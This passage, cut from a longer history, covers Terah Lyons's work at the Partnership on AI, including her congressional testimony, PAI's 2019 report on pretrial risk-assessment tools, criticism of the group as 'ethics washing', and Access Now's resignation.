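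She also wrote that PAI was "not a lobbying organization" but was intended to be a resource to policymakers. Its work could still include policy recommendations, so she seems to have meant that PAI would advise legislators without campaigning for particular bills.

Lyons's answers in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018) show that PAI's work was still at an early stage. The chairman, Will Hurd, asked for an AI equivalent of the three rules in *I, Robot*. Lyons offered PAI's tenets, which she called "essentially eight rules", and said that a central project for PAI was working out how developers could put them into practice. When Hurd asked about software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime, she said PAI had not yet formed a position, but that in her own view any discussion of AI in criminal justice had to consider the communities it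 affected.

She was clearer about bias. She said it could enter through the data and through the algorithms, which depend partly on who builds them. It could also appear in the results, when a system particularly harmed people who had no part in developing it. Hurd called this "incredibly helpful". On AI that could handle more general tasks, she said PAI's members disagreed about the timing but it was "probably decades" away. The October 2016 report had said much the same.

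Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked whether companies that followed agreed best practices should get some protection from lawsuits. Lyons took no position, but said nobody could develop such practices without policymakers. Buchanan worried that people would agree on practices that were nowhere near the best and "think our work is done". PAI faced the same danger, since best practices were to be one of its main products.

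Lyons asked Congress only for more conversations like the hearing and more exchange of knowledge between technologists and lawmakers. Clark went further, asking the government to measure AI progress systematically so that it would have early warning of dangerous capabilities. His proposal was close to the milestone tracking that the October 2016 report recommended. Lyons had worked on that report, but she did not mention it or her time at the White House in the hearing. PAI's own goals included regular updates on the state of AI, for its members and the public as much as for officials.

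### Lyons on regulation, jobs and diversity

In June 2019 Farrar interviewed Lyons for Chatham House, a London think tank (*Artificial Intelligence and Society*, 2019). He raised Elon Musk's comparison with seat belts, which the US government had taken ten years to require despite rising deaths, and asked whether it was too late to regulate AI. "It's not too late… yet", she replied, though she said it might be in some areas. She did not propose a particular law, but she was most worried about systems that used data out of context and harmed people who were already at risk.

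Lyons told Farrar that, from her own experience as a policymaker, it was "extremely evident" that governments had a "huge dearth of technical expertise". That year she also told VentureBeat, again citing her background, that almost no government was ready to make good policy on AI, mostly because officials did not understand the field well enough. These are her most direct statements of what she had learned in government. The 2016 report had likewise asked agencies to bring technical experts into rule-making. PAI could give officials access to experts, but many of them worked for companies the officials might need to regulate, so it could not fully replace expertise inside government.

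The December 2016 report forecast that automation would hit truck drivers hard. Lyons was less certain, and told Farrar that trucking might or might not become obsolete. Her main worry was a mismatch between workers and vacancies. More than 90 percent of American truck drivers are men, and she doubted that many would choose to move into care for the elderly, which was likely to be one of the most available jobs over the next 10 to 20 years. This is a problem for the retraining the White House had proposed, because training does not help people who do not want the job it leads to. She added that Japan has welcomed automation more readily because its population is ageing.

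She returned to the subjects of work and policy in podcasts. In an April 2018 episode from the accounting firm EY, she discussed data privacy and the government's role in developing new technology. All Turtles' *Building best practices for AI systems with Terah Lyons* summarised her view that public policy alone was not enough and that economies needed advance planning. In Intel's *Public Policy with Partnership on AI’s Terah Lyons* (2021), recorded near the end of her time at PAI, she discussed incentives for companies to build AI that helps workers and ways to measure whether it does.

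Lyons told VentureBeat that the lack of diversity in AI was a "step zero" problem because it determined who was in the room when people made decisions. She applied the same reasoning to organisations. Nonprofits had far less money than technology companies, and without pay and other support, she said, they "just really can't show up".

### The Partnership and the White House compared

| Point | At PAI before Lyons | New at PAI by April 2018 | Elsewhere in 2016 |
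|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | Equal board; working groups planned | Two co-chairs for each group, one from each side | White House workshops |
| Voluntary good practice | Founding purpose; eight tenets | Plan to put the tenets into practice | October report's requests to industry and AI professionals |
| Jobs | Furman on the board | Working group | December report |
| Fairness | In the founding press release | Working group | ProPublica's investigation; Recommendations 16 and 17 |
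| Safety | In the press release and tenets | Working group | Pittsburgh workshop; Recommendation 19 |
| Public benefit | In PAI's full name; Grand Challenges planned | Warning about harm from well-meant projects | Washington workshop; Recommendation 1 |

Convening was already a common approach. The day after PAI's launch, the computer scientist Greg Hager, who later wrote up the Washington workshop with Lyons and others, published a post about PAI with contributions from Horvitz. Hager (2016) wrote that a meeting of academics and companies had already called for a lasting way to continue their discussions, and that PAI was one. PAI also went further than OSTP had by giving outsiders votes on its board, but the founders had promised this in the original press release. The paired co-chairs may have been Lyons's idea, or the directors may have applied their own board's rule to the working groups.

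The founders also originated the idea of voluntary good practice and the promise not to lobby. PAI's four goals predate Lyons's 2018 testimony too. The Future of Privacy Forum's 2017 membership announcement, *FPF Joins Leading Civil Society Groups, Academics and Companies*, lists them in the same words she used.

Jobs are the only subject missing from the founding press release's list of research areas, so the White House may have had some influence on their inclusion, though more likely through Furman than Lyons. He joined first and helped oversee PAI's strategy, and his council had estimated in 2016 which jobs were at risk. PAI had its thematic pillars by May 2017, probably including labor. Lyons's contribution was helping to start the working group.

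Fairness and safety were already on the agenda at both the White House and PAI. Horvitz was talking about biased data in September 2016, and he and Amodei had both attended the Pittsburgh meetings on safety. Under Lyons, PAI put more emphasis on hearing from the people AI might harm. Her March 2017 remarks to Nextgov on automation policy show that she thought this was important before she joined. This is some of the best evidence that she brought an idea to PAI, although the ACLU and Human Rights Watch would surely have pressed for the same thing.

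Lyons's 2018 testimony took a different tone on public benefit from the write-up of the Washington workshop, which had included a complaint about the attention that worries about AI were getting. She warned that even "AI-for-good" could do unintended harm, and said that good intentions had to lead to good results for the people concerned. She may have changed her mind, or she may never have shared the complaint, since she was only one of the write-up's authors. In 2018 she was also speaking for more than 50 organisations.

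Support for civil society groups has the least obvious precedent in the White House consultation. The basic idea came from the directors, who had agreed on a fellowship for people at nonprofits five months before Lyons arrived. By 2018 she was describing a wider programme to help nonprofit Partners take a full part in the working groups alongside some of the richest companies in the world.

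## The Partnership's record under Lyons, 2019–2021

PAI took its first strong public position in April 2019, a year and a half after Lyons arrived, in a report on risk-assessment tools in American courts. VentureBeat called the report one of PAI's "first public and declarative actions" and noted that criminal justice might seem an odd choice for an organisation created by the world's biggest AI companies. Alice Xiang, a researcher at PAI, said the choice was deliberate.

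### How PAI made the report

The work began with Senate Bill 10, a law California passed in 2018 to abolish cash bail, the money a defendant pays to stay free until trial. The digital rights group EFF explained that every county would instead have to use a tool to sort each arrested person into low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing another crime that endangered the public. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, issued draft rules on how judges should use the results. In November 2018 PAI's staff asked academic members to help write a joint statement to the council, and later extended the work to the whole country.

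The result was the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published on 26 April 2019. PAI's staff wrote it with many of the Partners, and 30 to 40 organisations supplied suggestions or text. The working group on fairness, transparency and accountability had the most input. Peter Eckersley recalled on his homepage that he and his PAI colleagues brought together AI and data science experts, social scientists and lawyers, from both technology companies and civil society.

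According to a note at the front, the report attempts to present the widely held views of AI researchers as a whole, and its views should not be attributed to any particular member. This let PAI publish sharp criticism without getting every Partner to sign it, but it also meant that no company had committed to anything. The report credits staff and Partners collectively, so Lyons's own part in it is unknown.

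### The objections to the tools

Most of these tools are simple statistical models. Developers take records of past defendants and work out which features, such as age or criminal history, were associated with a later arrest or a missed court date. The tool then turns a new defendant's features into a score, often from 1 to 10. Supporters hoped that the tools would be more consistent than judges and fairer than cash bail, and that courts would lock up fewer people.

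The contributors' most basic objection was to the data. Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so developers usually train the tools on arrests. That would work for bank robbery, because banks report nearly every case. But police are much more likely to arrest black Americans than white Americans for possessing marijuana, although the two groups use it at similar rates. A tool trained on such records partly predicts what the police will do. Developers could try to correct the data with surveys of crime victims, but the contributors knew of no tool that did this.

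A high accuracy figure is not very reassuring either. If 1 percent of people will commit a violent crime, a tool that predicts nobody will is right 99 percent of the time but useless.

Leaving race out of the data does not remove the bias. The report's example is a car insurer that charges more for driving at night. Night driving is linked to accidents partly because some people drive home drunk from parties, but the insurer has no data on parties, so people who work night shifts pay more too. Similarly, one widely used court questionnaire asks how many of a defendant's friends have ever been arrested, and the answer can stand in for race.

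Two reasonable ideas of fairness also conflict mathematically. Suppose the police later rearrest 40 of every 100 defendants in one group and 20 of every 100 in another. A tool labels each defendant high risk or low risk, and in both groups the police rearrest 60 percent of those labeled high risk and 10 percent of those labeled low risk. The labels therefore mean the same thing for both groups, a property called calibration. To match the groups' overall rearrest rates, the tool must label 60 of every 100 people in the first group high risk, but only 20 of every 100 in the second. Among people the police never rearrest, it therefore wrongly labels 40 percent of the first group (24 out of 60) and 10 percent of the second (8 out of 80) high risk. Developers can even out those error rates, but then the labels stop meaning the same thing for both groups. The contributors treated the choice as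 a matter of law, policy and ethics as well as statistics, and suggested avoiding any tool that did extremely badly on either measure.

Many tools also combine the risk of missing court with the risk of rearrest in a single score. A parent without childcare may miss a hearing but be no danger to anyone, and a text reminder or a lift to court would solve the problem more cheaply than jailing the person.

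The last objection is that a score judges one person by what other people did, and better statistics would not answer it. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a sentencing case, the court ruled that a risk score could not be the deciding factor in whether someone went free. It noted that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age could score medium or high for risk of violence without ever having committed a violent offence.

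### Ten requirements and one principle

PAI set out ten "largely unfulfilled requirements" for governments to address before using the tools any further. The first three are about the tools themselves, the next three about the people who use them, and the last four about oversight:

1. Use training data that measure the outcome in question.
2. Measure and reduce bias in the statistical model.
3. Give separate scores for separate risks.
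4. Make each prediction, and the way the tool reached it, easy to interpret.
5. Show how uncertain the prediction is.
6. Train users in the nature and limits of the tools.
7. Make sure that the tools reflect public policy goals.
8. Open the designs and training data to outside research and criticism.
9. Keep enough data to reproduce a score, so that people can challenge it.
10. Evaluate, monitor and audit the tools once they are in use.

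As a general principle, PAI held that courts should not use the tools alone to detain anyone. Courts might reasonably release more people automatically on the strength of a low score, but a high score should lead to a prompt individual hearing. An overwhelming majority of the experts PAI consulted agreed that existing tools were not ready for more than that. They disagreed about whether any future tool could be good enough to justify detention without a hearing.

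The most radical passage, in a box on how to judge the tools, records the view of most people in PAI's discussions that the tools are better compared with other possible reforms. Those reforms might achieve the same aims more cheaply or with less risk to civil rights. Supporters usually compare the tools with human judges, who are also biased. A state that took the participants' view seriously might decide not to buy a tool at all. Most of the ten requirements, by contrast, are about how to make a tool acceptable.

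That may be why supporters of the tools found the report easy to accept. Four days after it came out, Arnold Ventures' *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) agreed with the report's principles. The philanthropic organisation described itself in the statement as a leader in studying and implementing pretrial tools.

### What happened to SB 10

The report came too late to affect SB 10's introduction. By January 2019, opponents had gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, which put the law on hold. California voters rejected the law in November 2020. There is no sign that PAI influenced the vote.

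California's courts kept using the tools anyway. In a 2025 letter about another bill, the Judicial Council of California said that a separate law, SB 36, requires courts to validate the tools at least every three years. A public report must also give each tool's predictive accuracy by gender, race and ethnicity. These duties resemble Requirements 2 and 10, but the Council did not connect them with PAI in the letter, and regular validation was not PAI's idea alone.

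### Ochigame's criticism

Rodrigo Ochigame thought that PAI should not have been advising anyone on how to use the tools. He had worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI member, in the AI ethics group of the lab's director, Joichi Ito. He argued in "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'", published in *The Intercept* on 20 December 2019, that technology companies promoted ethical AI to avoid legal limits on their products. He wrote that companies generally accept voluntary principles and mandatory technical adjustments that do little harm to profits, but oppose laws that restrict or ban a technology. Talk of reducing bias suits them, he wrote, because it assumes that the product will stay on sale.

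His evidence about PAI came more from the statement to the Judicial Council than from the report that followed. In December 2018 he and three colleagues objected to the draft statement. Their own research had led them to oppose the tools outright. One colleague complained that PAI was treating the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another wrote that members such as the ACLU and MIT made PAI look legitimate but had no power in it. The group urged Ito to leave and form a rival alliance.

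Ito stayed, but Ochigame quoted a private message in which Ito complained of PAI that "they water down stuff we try to say" about risk scores. According to the essay, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair, discussed in January 2019 how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said they had started with better intentions. Neither man responded to requests for comment.

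PAI did change its statement, and the final version noted that many experts thought a court could never justly detain someone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and thought it had cost the companies nothing, because none of PAI's major firms sold pretrial tools. He pointed out that facial recognition was a much larger market, in which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all operated.

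Some of this is overstated. Nonprofits held half the seats on PAI's board, so they had some power, even if the Media Lab's researchers saw little of it. They could also disagree in public. Two Partners, Upturn and the AI Now Institute, joined a coalition that sent the Judicial Council its own, much tougher comments, which PAI quoted in its report. The report was also firmer than the statement, because it turned the view of "many experts" into a general principle. Pressure from members such as Ochigame's group may well have helped.

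Ochigame's criticism about lobbying was stronger. PAI's founders had said it did not intend to lobby. Yet its staff told members in 2018 that "there is room to impact this legislation", and then sent a statement to the body writing the rules. Ochigame accepted that this might not legally count as lobbying. It was still an attempt to shape the policy, and PAI would have done better to say so openly.

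PAI does not seem to have published a reply to the essay, but Lyons answered the general charge of "ethics washing" the same year in a VentureBeat interview, *Partnership on AI's Terah Lyons talks ethics washing, moonshots, and power*. She said that PAI's work "stands for itself" and that large-scale change was only possible when the most powerful institutions sat at the table with the least powerful. That is a fair argument for having companies as members, but it does not address Ito's complaint about what then happened to the advice. A WIRED UK profile of Lyons called the standards for risk assessment "unenforceable", though possibly useful to developers who wanted to ask themselves the right questions.

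### Incidents, documentation and manipulated media

In November 2020 PAI launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems had caused safety, fairness or other problems in the real world. It was meant to let developers look up earlier failures and avoid repeating them. The database lasted, and a separate nonprofit took it over in 2022. The database's effect on companies is hard to judge, because developers who read about a failure and avoid it have no reason to say so publicly.

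ABOUT ML was a project on documenting machine-learning systems, which means recording how developers built a system and what it should and should not do. PAI wanted to develop and test ways of writing these records, then get organisations to use them widely. By the time Lyons left, the project had produced a collection of real examples and started a study of how to include more people in AI development. The examples show that some organisations were documenting their systems, but they may have been doing so before the project began.

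The work on manipulated media dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. PAI oversaw a deepfake detection challenge in which Facebook and Microsoft took part. It also studied how people react to labels on altered media, gathered advice on detection tools, and set up a steering committee of media organisations, companies, academics and civil society groups. Lyons later cited the challenge as an example of companies making incremental changes, though entering a research contest is a much smaller step than changing how a social network handles fake videos.

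Horvitz described all three projects when Lyons left, and he did not name a company that had changed its practice because of them.

### Access Now leaves

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined PAI in 2019 with some reservations, writing that ethical principles could "only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow. It hoped that PAI would create and enforce ways of holding companies to account. It resigned on 13 October 2020.

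In its letter, Access Now gave two main reasons for leaving. First, civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in PAI, and PAI had not changed the attitudes of member companies or got them to consult civil society systematically. Second, Access Now wanted human rights assessments and an outright ban on technologies such as facial recognition that enable mass surveillance, but PAI's members disagreed so widely that its publications could never match that position. Access Now thought its time was better spent elsewhere because more governments were becoming open to bans. The letter's tone was friendly, and Access Now thanked PAI for "a good learning experience".

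The second reason would have applied to almost any organisation that included both sides. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) pointed out that the ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF, all members of PAI, had led or supported bans on facial recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft were among its best-known sellers. PAI had published an educational guide to the technology that year without taking a position on its use. As Ochigame's argument would predict, PAI had taken a stand on a product its main funders did not sell but stayed neutral on one that some of them did. However, a group whose members could not agree would also be expected to stay neutral, so PAI's neutrality does not prove that the companies blocked anything.

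Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact and was not always "in the best position to take a stance". She said that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had done only two years of programme work. She thought its work on fairness had influenced how companies handled the subject internally, but she declined to name any of them. VentureBeat added that PAI rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Confidentiality probably made companies more willing to talk, but it also prevented outsiders from checking Lyons's claim, which Access Now did not believe after a year as a member.

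In June 2020, during the largest protests in US history, Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary halts to sales of facial recognition to the police. This was the clearest change PAI's founders made on the technology, and PAI had not asked for it.

Other nonprofit members do not seem to have answered Access Now in public. The closest thing to a case for staying is an earlier comment by Christina Colclough of the union federation UNI Global, who later joined the Partnership's board. In the *PAI 2019 Annual Report*, she wrote that AI could not serve society without "numerous voices and perspectives around the table", and that PAI offered "invaluable spaces" to meet and learn. Access Now had agreed that this access was useful, saying it had learned from its peers, but the two groups differed on whether access was enough. It might be enough for a union with few other ways to meet AI developers,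 while a group campaigning for bans had less to gain.

### Lyons's departure and PAI since 2021

Lyons left on 31 January 2021, after a little over three years, to take up a new opportunity and attend to personal commitments. In *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*, Horvitz wrote that she had taken PAI "into the air and on the first leg of its journey". His list of achievements began with the "important caveats" about risk-assessment tools, followed by later research on risk scores during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lyons wrote that PAI had gone from "an experiment in multi-stakeholder design to a lasting institution" and, without giving examples, that it had influenced positive outcomes in business, government and the social sector. Farewell messages are rarely critical, but her claim that PAI would last has held up well.

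Rebecca Finlay, a board member and vice-president of the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, became acting executive director. The board promised a global search for a permanent replacement and appointed Finlay chief executive in October 2021.

Under Finlay, PAI followed up its advice more firmly. In 2023 it published a framework for the responsible use of synthetic media, meaning images, video and audio made with AI. Organisations that signed up had to write a case study of how they applied it. According to the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 24* (2025), PAI published 16 of these in 2024, including ones from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS. The case studies are the organisations' own accounts rather than audits, but they made public the kind of detail that Lyons had declined to give in 2020.

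PAI had 89 members in September 2019 and over 100 when Access Now left. Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists about 140, including the Korea AI Safety Institute. The ACLU, the AI Now Institute, Upturn and the MIT Media Lab are still members, despite Ochigame's advice. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and EFF are not listed, and PAI does not say why. Companies provided 53 percent of PAI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47 percent, so it depends less on corporate money than it did at the start.

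PAI's current programmes cover jobs, AI safety, public policy, the use of AI by large organisations, and AI and human connection, which grew out of the media work. In 2025 PAI published guidance on involving affected people in AI development and on collecting demographic data to detect discrimination. It also contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a NIST report cited PAI's study of how companies document the effects of their models after release.

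In January 2024, Lyons joined JPMorgan Chase, which is now a PAI Partner. The company's *Our Team* page lists her as global head of AI and data policy.
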